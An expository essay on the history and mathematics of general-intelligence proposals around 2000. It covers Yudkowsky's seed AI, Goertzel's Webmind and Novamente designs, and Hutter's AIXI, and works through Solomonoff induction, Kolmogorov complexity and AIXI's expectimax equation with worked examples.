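# AIXI, Solomonoff Induction and the Cognitive Blueprints for General Intelligence around 2000

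## Two proposals for general intelligence around 2000

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that is meant to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, published it in April 2000 in the report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is a single rule for choosing actions, with no separate components for memory, vision or language, and no computer can carry it out exactly. In the same years, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel were drawing up cognitive blueprints, which are designs that specify the parts of a general mind (memory, senses, concepts, goals) and how they interact.

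Both camps wanted to know what a machine would need to handle any problem, not only the one its builders had in mind. This was unusual at a time when most AI researchers wrote programs for particular jobs, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or proving theorems. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) call such work "narrow AI" in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a volume with chapters from both camps. They doubted that narrow successes would add up to a general mind, because the best way to build one faculty by itself is often a poor way to build it inside a larger system. Hutter began from the related difficulty that, except in special cases, a designer knows neither the goal nor the environment in advance.

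Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, reported an estimate by the entrepreneur Peter Voss that 80% of people in AI did not believe in general intelligence at all. Of the rest, 80% thought it impossible or very far off, and 80% of those who remained worked on specialised projects anyway, for money or for academic reasons. That leaves fewer than one researcher in a hundred working on general intelligence. The repeated 80% is obviously a guess, though the general picture matches the one in the 2007 volume. Universities already had broad cognitive architectures, notably Soar and ACT-R, but by Goertzel and Pennachin's account these had become tools for modelling human thinking on limited tasks.

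### Yudkowsky and seed AI

On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky, then eighteen, announced *Coding A Transhuman AI* in a mailing-list post. He wrote that the document was about half finished and already 210 kilobytes long. One of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs". He had started it after Max More, a writer on transhumanism, challenged the claim that an AI as capable as a human would lead to one far more capable.

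Seed AI was Yudkowsky's answer to that challenge. In a November 1999 post, he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The first redesign makes the system more intelligent, and the more intelligent system then redesigns itself again. This repeats until the system reaches the limits of the available hardware or can invent new technology, such as nanotechnology, that would remove those limits.

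A seed AI needs a good deal of intelligence before it can improve its own intelligence, so a plan for one has to include a plan for a general mind. Yudkowsky (2002), replying to another list member, guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into self-improvement, and 10% into making the system "Friendly", his term for an AI that benefits humans and does not harm them.

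On 18 May 2000 Yudkowsky released a rewritten edition of the text, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In a more restrained notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, he wrote that the paper covered how to build a general intelligence and the particular issues of one that modifies itself, and that he expected to extend it considerably. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, and version 2.2.0 followed on 7 September.

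Yudkowsky split the document in two on 18 May 2001, according to the version history in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The half on goals and safety became *Creating Friendly AI*, which reached version 1.0 on 15 June 2001. The half on the design of the mind became "General Intelligence and Seed AI", which continued the old numbering as version 2.3.

None of this was working software. In August 2001, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed what would have to happen first. The parts had to work in isolation, then work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, whose every step the programmers had planned beforehand. Such milestones make sense only for a blueprint, because a builder has to know what the parts are before testing them one at a time, and the hard step is getting them to run together.

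### Goertzel: Webmind, then Novamente

From 1997, Goertzel and his colleagues at Webmind Inc. turned a conceptual and mathematical theory of mind into a detailed software design and wrote a large part of the code. Goertzel reported that the AI team had 50 scientists and engineers on four continents at its peak. The programs were meant to run on the Internet, converse in simple English, learn what their users wanted and predict economic and political data. In his "integrative" approach, many specialised modules would run on a common software base, and intelligent behaviour was supposed to arise from their interaction.

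Webmind Inc. ran out of money when the market for technology start-ups fell, and it closed on 2 April 2001, as Goertzel (2001) recorded in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*. That same month he still predicted that, with new funding, the core team could finish a first version in 9 to 24 months. He thought the program would be able to rewrite its own source code within another couple of years, so he too wanted a seed AI. The two men were reading each other's work, and *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Goertzel, whom it identifies as Webmind's chief technology officer.

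Webmind's successor was Novamente, and Goertzel's CV (2021) lists him as chief executive and chief scientist of Novamente LLC from 2001 to 2011. The new design kept many of Webmind's ideas but was based less on the human brain, because the team kept finding methods that ran more efficiently on the hardware they had. When Goertzel and Pennachin wrote their introduction to the 2007 volume, they estimated that the implementation was about 25% complete, and a start-up called Biomind was using the finished part to analyse genetic data. The forecast of April 2001 had failed by then, a fair example of how badly even an experienced team could misjudge the work needed to turn a detailed design into a running mind.

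### Hutter's report and its vocabulary

Hutter had a doctorate in physics, and he had neither a company nor a plan to build anything. His 62-page report lists a street address in Munich but no institution. According to his own page for the report, he presented the work on 5 April 2000 at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute near Lugano, and on 4 May at the Technical University of Munich. He joined Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA that year. A 13-page version, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), has an IDSIA report number. Hutter presented this version at the European Conference on Machine Learning (ECML) on 6 September 2001, and it appeared in the proceedings. He later posted a comment from one of the reviewers, who called it a definite accept and thought the theory might inspire AI for years or even decades if its claims were true.

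The theory rests on a handful of terms, most of them standard in computer science.

An **agent** is anything that takes in information and outputs actions, and its **environment** is whatever responds to those actions. In each cycle, the agent acts, the environment returns an input, and the agent updates its internal state. The input consists of an observation and a number, the **reward**, which Hutter called "credit" in 2000. The agent's task is to maximize the total of its future rewards. In a game of chess against an unknown opponent, the actions are the agent's moves, the observations are the opponent's replies, and the reward may stay at zero until the game ends.

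An agent's **policy** is a rule that gives its next action for every possible history of actions and inputs. Two agents with the same policy behave identically, whatever their internal workings, so Hutter could define an ideal agent without describing its parts.

A **program** is a finite list of instructions for a computer. It can serve as an agent's policy or as the rules of an environment. Talking about "all programs" requires a fixed machine to run them on. Theorists use a **universal Turing machine**, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. As Yudkowsky's glossary explains, Alan Turing showed that a very wide class of computers can all simulate one another, given enough time and memory. The choice of universal machine therefore doesn't affect what programs can compute, but it does determine how long each program is, just as the same instructions take more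 words in one language than in another.

A **prior** is the set of weights someone gives to the possible hypotheses before seeing any evidence. **Bayesian updating** is the rule for revising those weights as evidence comes in. Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one coin with heads on both sides, and you take one out without looking. The prior gives each coin a weight of 1/2. After a toss, you multiply each coin's weight by the probability that it would give the result you saw, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. One head raises the weight of the two-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, and three heads in a row raise it to 8/9. A tail at any point reduces it to 0.

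Decision theory gives the best policy for an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, showed how to predict data without knowing the true probabilities, by starting from a prior over programs. Hutter replaced the true probabilities in decision theory with Solomonoff's prior. He called the resulting agent AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stands for the prior, and spelled it AIXI in the conference version of his paper. Because the agent is uncomputable, he also defined AIXItl, a variant with limits on program length and running time.

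### Side by side in one book

By 2002 Goertzel and his Novamente colleague Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters for a book on general intelligence. That April, Yudkowsky announced a draft of his chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), and gave the book's working title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". Springer published the book in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. In the preface, the editors present "Artificial General Intelligence" as a new name for a body of work that had none. The phrase had been in use since at least 2002, when it appeared in the working title, and Hutter's page for his conference paper links to discussions on an "AGI mailing list" from 2002 and 2003.

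In the book, the chapter on Novamente starts on page 63, Hutter's account of AIXI on page 227 and Yudkowsky's chapter on page 389. Yudkowsky's is the longest of the three, at more than a hundred pages. About eighty of those pages describe how a general mind divides into levels and seventeen cover seed AI, which is close to the proportions in his guess about effort.

In their introduction, Goertzel and Pennachin sorted AI projects into eight categories: symbolic, symbolic with a focus on uncertainty, neural-net, evolutionary, artificial life, program search, embedded and integrative. They put AIXI under program search, where researchers start from a formal theory of intelligence and define algorithms that provably achieve it but are impractical to run. The researchers then look for practical approximations that give up some of the generality. Goertzel and Pennachin put Novamente under integrative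 because it combined ideas from several older methods in one framework. They warned that simply joining modules together would not work, and they had found that most of the borrowed ideas needed reinventing.

Yudkowsky's design did not fit well into any category. The editors called it integrative "in a sense", but he derived it from his own theory of how human intelligence works rather than by combining existing algorithms.

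This makes the blueprint designs look less alike than they were. Later in the same introduction, the editors sorted the designs again by how much each drew on the human brain and mind. They grouped Novamente with Yudkowsky's design because both projects took explicit guidance from the brain and the mind. They placed OOPS, a program-search system by Schmidhuber, among the approaches that drew very little on the science of human intelligence. They did not list AIXI there, but it clearly belongs with OOPS because Hutter derived it from decision theory and the theory of computation. The second sorting is more useful for comparing AIXI with the blueprints.

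The editors had a stake in the integrative approach because Novamente was their own project, and they gave the approach an excellent chance of achieving general intelligence. They also conceded that the chapters contradicted one another so thoroughly that many of the authors had to be wrong on important points, and that a different set of categories would probably seem more natural in ten years.

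In the preface, the editors distinguished work on general intelligence from purely theoretical research, but admitted that some of their chapters came close to the theoretical side. They included these chapters because the ideas seemed likely to lead to technical designs later or matched designs by other contributors. They wrote that Hutter's and Schmidhuber's work, including AIXI, offered no practical way to engineer a general intelligence but did give a meaningful formal statement of the field's ultimate goal.

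## Solomonoff induction: predicting by weighing every program

Solomonoff induction is the part of AIXI that learns. It predicts what comes next by averaging over all programs that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Solomonoff found the method in 1960 and described several versions of it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), where he conceded that he had few rigorous results.

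The data arrive as a string of bits, such as 010101, and the task is to give a probability for the next bit. Many problems fit this description. Computers already store weather records, share prices and video as bits, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that classification, regression and concept learning are all sequence prediction in another form. The **source** is the environment that generates the bits. The predictor cannot influence it, just as a forecaster cannot influence the weather.

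### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The method needs a measure of simplicity. The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal Turing machine U:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program and l(p) is its length. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because hardly any such list has a program much shorter than the list. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published this measure in 1965 and used it to define a string as random if its complexity is about equal to its length. In his lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff recalled that Kolmogorov had not yet read the 1964 paper. Kolmogorov later publicised the paper in the Soviet Union,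 where it was better known for many years than in the United States.

Solomonoff's own central object was the **universal prior**, which Hutter writes as ξ. Imagine feeding the machine random bits, one coin flip at a time, as if they were a program. ξ(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with x. Coin flips produce any particular program of l bits with probability 2^(−l), so

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p for which U's output starts with x.

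*Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) prevents double counting by including a program in the sum only if it would no longer produce x without its last bit. To predict the next bit, you compare the prior ξ's value for x followed by a 1 with its value for x followed by a 0. Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more, so these two values add up to less than ξ(x), which makes ξ a semimeasure. Solomonoff rescaled the values into probabilities that add up to 1.

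Hutter traced the scheme to three older ideas. The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that one should keep every explanation that fits the evidence, so the sum includes every program whose output starts with the data. William of Occam, a medieval friar, preferred simpler explanations, so each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Bayes' rule updates the weights as new evidence arrives, by dropping programs that gave the wrong bit and keeping the relative weights of the rest. Taken strictly, Occam's advice conflicts with Epicurus's because it discards all but the simplest explanation. The universal prior is a compromise that keeps the complicated explanations but gives them much less weight.

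### A worked example

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit. "Repeat 01" takes 10 bits, and "print 010101, then zeros" takes 16. The lengths are illustrative, since real ones depend on the machine, and the full sum includes infinitely many programs. The weights are 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and 2^(−16), or 1/65,536, so the shorter program counts 64 times as much.

| Data so far | Weights, "repeat 01" to "then zeros" | Next bit from each program | Prediction |
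|---|---|---|---|
| 010101 | 64 to 1 | 0 and 0 | 0, with certainty |
| 0101010 | 64 to 1 | 1 and 0 | 1, with probability 64/65 (98.5%) |
| 01010101 | 1 to 0 | 0 (one program left) | 0, with certainty |

Both programs give 0 as the seventh bit, so seeing a 0 there doesn't change their relative weights. A bit can favor one program over another only if they predict different values for it. They differ on the eighth bit, and the 64-to-1 weights give a probability of 64/65 that it is 1. Seeing a 1 rules out "then zeros", while seeing a 0 rules out "repeat 01" and leaves all the weight on "then zeros", which previously had 1/65 of it.

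The certainty about the seventh bit comes from leaving out the other programs. Adding "print 010101, then ones", which is also 16 bits long, would lower the probability that the seventh bit is 0 to 65/66. The full sum always includes a program that predicts the other bit, so the prediction never reaches certainty.

### Averaging and picking the shortest program

Solomonoff induction weighs every program that fits the data, though people often describe it as finding the shortest one. Finding the shortest program is closer to minimum description length (MDL), a method that picks the single hypothesis with the shortest total description, counting both the hypothesis itself and the data encoded with its help. When every hypothesis is a program that reproduces the data exactly, MDL picks the shortest one.

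Solomonoff induction can disagree with a prediction from the shortest program alone. Suppose the shortest program that fits the data has 10 bits and gives 1 as the next bit, while five 12-bit programs fit equally well and give 0. Each 12-bit program has a quarter of the weight of the 10-bit one, so the five together outweigh it by 5 to 4, and Solomonoff induction gives 0 a probability of 5/9.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011) write in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that the choice between a single hypothesis and the mixture depends on the task. An explanation requires naming one hypothesis, but the mixture gives better predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter add that decisions depend only on predictions, so an agent never needs to settle on one model.

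Picking the shortest program is still a reasonable shortcut. By the coding theorem, which *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses, the shortest program for a complete string has at least a fixed fraction of the total weight of all programs for that string. The fraction depends on the machine and is not guaranteed to be more than half.

### Dominance and the convergence theorem

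In 1964 Solomonoff had no proof that his method would predict well. In 1968 he refereed a paper by David Willis that defined the method precisely. Willis showed that the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one approaches 1 on average, but this result still allowed individual predictions to be far off. Solomonoff strengthened it into the convergence theorem he published in 1978.

The theorem depends on a property called **dominance**. Let μ be the true source, given as a rule that assigns a probability to every finite string, and suppose that some program computes it. K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program. Then, for every string x,

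ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ) − O(1)) · μ(x)

where O(1) stands for a constant that depends on the machine but not on x. However long the data get, the universal prior never gives them less than a fixed fraction of the probability that the true source gives them.

A fair coin is a simple example of why this holds. Some short program, c bits long, copies the rest of its input to the output, so when any n bits follow it, the machine prints those n bits. Every string of length n therefore has a weight of at least 2^(−c) · 2^(−n), which is 2^(−c) times its probability under a fair coin. A sum over deterministic programs can cover a random source because the input supplies the randomness. Hutter noted that, up to a constant factor, the universal prior equals a weighted sum over probabilistic sources ρ, each with weight 2^(−K(ρ)). One term in that sum belongs to the true source and no other term is negative,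 so dominance follows.

The convergence theorem, in the form that Hutter gave in December 2000, is

Σₖ Σ μ(x₁…xₖ₋₁) · (ξ(xₖ | x₁…xₖ₋₁) − μ(xₖ | x₁…xₖ₋₁))² < ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1)

where k runs over all steps and the inner sum runs over all strings x₁…xₖ. At each step, take the predicted probability of each possible next bit, subtract the true probability and square the difference. Add the results for 0 and 1, average over the histories that the source could have produced, and add up the averages over all future steps. The total is finite, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

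The proof from dominance takes four steps:

1. Take logarithms. For a string of any length, ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant.
2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. The logarithm therefore splits into a sum with one term per bit.
3. Average each term over what the source might do. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is at least as large as the squared differences in the theorem.
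4. The squared differences therefore add up to no more than the divergences, and the divergences add up to no more than the limit in step 1.

The bound does not depend on the length of the data. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that the same reasoning works for any mixture, so if the true source has prior weight w, the total divergence is at most ln(1/w).

For a source with a 100-bit program, the bound is 100 × 0.693, or about 69, plus the constant. In April, Hutter had given half this figure, about 35, for the same theorem because he averaged over the two possible next bits instead of summing over them. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the larger total, so a bound of 69 allows about 3,500 such predictions, ignoring the constant. That number is negligible for a source that runs forever, but the bound offers little reassurance to a forecaster with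 a few hundred observations.

Counting wrong guesses makes the bound easier to grasp. If the source is deterministic and the predictor always guesses the likelier bit, the errors number at most about 1.4 for each bit of the source's program, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). That comes to about 139 errors for a 100-bit source. On a noisy source, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes. Call the number of its mistakes E. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, a paper of Hutter's from 1999, gives a limit on the additional ones:

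extra errors ≤ H + √(4EH + H²), where H is less than ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant.

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four, and K(μ) is again 100. Over 10,000 flips, the informed predictor makes about 2,500 errors and Solomonoff's makes at most about 905 more, again leaving out the constant. Over a million flips, the informed predictor makes about 250,000 errors and Solomonoff's makes at most about 8,400 more. The maximum excess therefore falls from 36% of the informed predictor's errors to just over 3%.

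None of these bounds determines when the errors happen. Solomonoff concluded that errors on individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the data. This holds on average, but a large isolated error can still occur late in the sequence, because the total would remain finite. For example, a source that prints a million zeros and then switches to ones has a short program, but the predictor will not anticipate the switch. Solomonoff discussed a similar case, in which someone asks a system about algebra until it is accurate and then asks about linguistics. A source that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer description, so the bound on the total error is larger from the start.

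### How much work simplicity does

In the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) disputes advocates' frequent claim that the theorem justifies Occam's razor. The proof needs only dominance, a property of any prior that gives every computable source some positive weight, including priors that favour complicated sources over many simple ones. On this view, Occam's razor does not help explain why the predictions converge.

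That seems right about convergence, but the size of the bound depends on the weight given to the true source. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so all but a few of the infinitely many sources must have tiny weights. Sunehag and Hutter point out that weights based on a universal machine are at least a constant times those from any other computable coding of the hypotheses. Weighting by program length therefore gives a bound within a constant of the best available for every source at once. This is a good reason to use the prior when you know nothing else, but it is not evidence that the world is simple. If the world has a long program, the bound is correspondingly large.

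### Nobody can compute the prior

Computing ξ(x) exactly would require knowing which programs eventually print x. No general procedure can determine this, because a program that hasn't printed x yet may still do so. At best, one can run more and more programs for longer, adding each one's weight when it prints x. The running total rises towards ξ(x), but nobody can tell how close it is. The probabilities for the next bit are even harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals, so the estimates can move away from the right value before returning to it.

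A cleverer definition would not help, because any method that learns every computable sequence must be uncomputable. Sterkenburg shows this with a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, a

 program can compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and then write down a bit to which it gave no more than 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never does better on it than a coin flip.

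This did not trouble Solomonoff. He noted that the Greeks could not write √2 as a ratio of whole numbers, but that people had used approximations to it long before mathematicians understood the problem. He admitted that the analogy is imperfect, because we know how large the error can be in each approximation to √2 but not in approximations to the universal prior. He answered that users care more about accurate predictions than about closeness to the ideal, and they can measure accuracy on data. He had also called the theory a "gold standard" for practical systems.

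Sterkenburg objects that the standard gives little guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and time limit. Every approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. The idea has nonetheless regained some attention with deep learning, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies how robust learned approximations are.

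### The source may not be computable

The convergence theorem assumes that some program computes the true probabilities. Nobody has shown that nature meets this condition. One reply drops the assumption and treats each ρ in the mixture as a rival forecaster. Charge every forecaster −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so that a 50% forecast costs 1 bit and a confident correct one costs almost nothing. Dominance then gives

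cost of ξ ≤ cost of ρ + K(ρ) + O(1)

on every sequence, whatever produced it. A rival with a 100-bit program can never get more than 100 bits ahead, plus the constant. If any computable method predicts the data well, Solomonoff induction does too.

This is the strongest defence of the theory because it requires no assumptions about the world, but Sterkenburg finds a gap in it. Solomonoff induction is usually compared only with computable rivals on the grounds that people can use only computable methods. Solomonoff induction is not computable, so by that test people cannot use it either.

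The predictions can also succeed on some sources that no program computes, such as a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that the predictions still approach the right value for such a coin, though in a weaker sense than for a computable source. Intuitively, a program can state the first few digits of the probability, and as data accumulate, the gain in accuracy from stating more digits outweighs the penalty for a longer program.

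### The choice of machine

The prior depends on the universal machine because program lengths do. If a translator of c bits lets one machine run another's programs, the complexity of any string on the first machine exceeds its complexity on the second by at most c. This result, called invariance, is why theorists often treat the choice of machine as a detail, but c can be arbitrarily large. A 1,000-bit translator can add about 690 to the bound on total squared error. Sterkenburg stresses that, for a fixed string, the ratio between the probabilities two machines assign to it can be "literally anything".

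Sunehag and Hutter show the effect with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. The carrot gets probability 1/2 if the first bit of the code separates fruit from vegetables and the second separates apples from oranges, but 1/3 if each item has its own letter in a three-letter alphabet. In the 010101 example, a machine with a built-in 4-bit instruction for "print 010101, then zeros" would reverse the odds to 64 to 1 in favour of zeros. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which an emerald is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and a language with a short word for "grue" makes "all emeralds are grue" the simpler theory.

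Defenders reply, first, that the data eventually correct for the choice of machine. With the reversed odds, the predictor gets the eighth bit wrong and then drops the zeros program for good. More generally, the priors of any two universal machines dominate each other, so their predictions almost surely converge, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* confirms that even terrible machines succeed in the long run. The second reply comes from Solomonoff, who called the dependence on the machine a "Necessary Feature" because it lets users build in what they already know. They can give short codes to functions that are likely to matter for a problem. He called the idea that one universal prior serves for every problem a "half truth", because such a prior will work, but usually too slowly to be of much use.

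Neth argues that defenders cannot both answer the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to convergence and answer the charge of uncomputability by appealing to approximation, because approximations need not converge with each other. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. Each can then give positive probability to a future in which the two move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. Admitting only approximations that rule out the same sequences would require a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. In response to the suggestion that an approximation is only a tool for calculating what the ideal prior implies, Neth doubts that any physical system could hold an uncomputable prior.

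The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who calls the universal prior objective. It matters less to Solomonoff, who wanted the machine to encode the user's knowledge and so never needed different users to agree.

All of this concerns only prediction, where the predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted. When predictions guide actions, a badly chosen machine may keep an agent from ever trying the actions that would correct its predictions. Beings simulated by one of the programs might also try to manipulate those predictions.

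## AIXI: choosing actions under Solomonoff's prior

AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior to choose actions, which affect what the agent sees and what reward it gets. Hutter built it in two steps, starting with an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment.

### The agent that knows its environment

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls the first agent AIμ, after the true environment μ. The action, observation and reward in cycle k are aₖ, oₖ and rₖ. Given the history so far and the agent's next action, μ gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. The agent runs for m cycles and chooses each action to maximize the expected total reward over the remaining cycles.

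With one cycle left, the agent multiplies each possible reward by its probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. With two cycles left, an action's value also includes the reward the agent can expect in the last cycle, assuming it will choose well once it has seen what happens in this one. The same reasoning works for any number of cycles:

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · μ(oₖrₖ…oₘrₘ | history, aₖ…aₘ)

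"Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. Each "max" picks the best action for its cycle, and each Σ averages over what the environment might return. Computer scientists call this an expectimax search.

The maxima and averages alternate in the order of events because the agent can use only what it has already seen. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land in one cycle and earns 1 in the next for naming the side that came up. The average over the coin's outcomes comes before the maximum over answers, so the agent can give a different answer for each outcome and expects to earn 1. If it had to name the side before the toss, the maximum would come first and it would expect only 1/2.

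The search grows exponentially with the number of cycles planned ahead. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, each cycle multiplies the number of branches by eight, so ten cycles produce about a billion.

Standard methods in decision theory describe the world as a set of states that an agent can return to. Hutter used the complete history as the state, so no state occurs twice. The agent therefore does not have to assume that its latest observation contains everything relevant, or that the rules of the environment stay the same.

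AIμ is ordinary decision theory in a new notation, and Hutter did not claim it was original. It maximizes expected reward in μ by definition, but the designer has to know μ to build the agent.

### Replacing the true environment

The second step removes the need to know μ. A candidate environment is now a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. It must print its response to one action before it reads the next, so it can't react to anything the agent has yet to do. Its weight is 2^(−l(q)), as in Solomonoff induction. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

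aₖ := arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_q 2^(−l(q))

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

- **U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ** means that the universal machine U, running q on a given series of actions, prints a given series of observations and rewards. The series starts at cycle 1, so a program that gets any part of the actual past wrong drops out.
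- **Σ_q 2^(−l(q))** adds up the weights of the remaining programs that produce this particular future. It takes the place of μ.
- **[rₖ + … + rₘ]** is the total reward in that future, from the present cycle to the last.
- **max and Σ**, in alternation, are the same expectimax search as before.
- **arg max_aₖ** gives the action to take now. In the next cycle, the agent does the whole calculation again with one more observation and reward in its history.

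The weights of the remaining programs don't add up to 1. This doesn't affect which action AIXI chooses, because dividing the weights by their total would scale the value of every action by the same factor. As in Solomonoff induction, the deterministic programs also cover random environments.

Some programs stop printing partway through. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one can think of this as a chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, although the theory does not depend on that interpretation.

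*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. An agent designed for a particular environment can do better there.

### An example with two environments

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, and the agent can go left or right. Environment A, a 10-bit program, gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. Environment B, a 12-bit program, gives a reward of 1 for left and 4 for right. A's weight is 2^(−10) and B's is 2^(−12), a ratio of 4 to 1, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2.

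With one step remaining, going left gives a certain reward of 1. Going right gives an average reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so AIXI goes left.

With two steps left, the agent can use what it learns from the first step in the second:

| First action | Total if A is true (0.8) | Total if B is true (0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, then 1 = 2 | 1, then 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Right | 0, then 1 = 1 | 4, then 4 = 8 | 2.4 |

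Both programs predict a reward of 1 for going left, so if the agent goes left first, the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and it goes left again, for a total of 2. Going right first shows which program is correct. A reward of 0 rules out B, so the agent goes left in the second step, while a reward of 4 rules out A, so it goes right again. The expected total for going right first is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, so AIXI goes right first.

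An agent that knew the true environment from the start would expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. AIXI expects 0.8 less because it does not know which environment is true. This difference is the reward of 1 that it gives up in the first step if A is true, multiplied by A's weight of 0.8.

AIXI explores without the added rule that many learning programs need, such as taking a random action now and then. It explores when it expects the information to increase later reward by more than the reward it gives up to get it. The equation already includes this comparison because later actions can depend on earlier observations, which requires a horizon of more than one step.

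Hutter showed the problem with a short horizon in a small example of function minimisation, where the agent looks for the input with the lowest value. There are two inputs, and each has a value of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The agent tries the first input and gets 2. The other has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that minimises only the next value repeats the first input forever. An agent that minimises the total over several steps may choose differently. Trying the other input raises the expected value of the next step by 0.5, but it has a one-in-four chance of revealing a 1, which would lower the value of every later step by 1. The two choices have equal expected totals with three steps left, and with four or more the agent should try the other input. Hutter proved that, for any finite set of inputs, the version of the agent with a universal prior tests all of them if its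 horizon is long enough.

### Turning tasks into rewards

Hutter's case for a single equation depends on restating other tasks as problems of maximising reward. In chess, for example, the agent gets a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing.

If an agent knows it is facing a perfect opponent, the equation reduces to minimax, the standard strategy for such games, provided the horizon reaches the end of the game. A perfect opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the agent, so the average over replies has only one term, and the alternating maxima and averages become alternating maxima and minima.

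AIXI starts without knowing the rules of chess. A single game would teach it little because the result comes too late to use, so Hutter imagined a long series of games. If an illegal move loses at once, the agent quickly learns which moves are legal. It then learns which positions lose and which lead to them, and puts off defeat for as long as it can. Eventually it wins by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent is rewarded. Hutter expected it to play minimax from then on and beat every grandmaster. Against an opponent who makes mistakes, it could do better than minimax by learning to exploit them. He called this discussion "rather informal". It is a plausible account of how AIXI would learn, but it puts no bound on the number of games needed.

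Learning chess from wins and losses alone is slow. Supervised learning, in which a teacher gives examples with the right answers, can be much faster. Hutter argued that AIXI would learn to use such a teacher without any change to the equation. For example, the agent might observe pairs, such as a picture and the word "tree", mixed with questions that show a picture and a question mark. It gets a reward of 1 for answering a question correctly and 0 otherwise.

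If the agent got only questions, it could learn about the right answers only from the reward, at no more than one bit per cycle. Learning a set of answers that takes 1,000 bits to describe would require at least about 1,000 cycles. The examples carry far more information. Any short program that predicts them well must contain the relation between pictures and words, whatever rewards the agent has received. The agent then needs the rewards only to learn that it should answer each question with the matching word. This takes a small, fixed amount of information, however complicated the relation is. The argument is again informal, but it explains how a single reward signal could be enough for an agent that gets most of its knowledge from observations.

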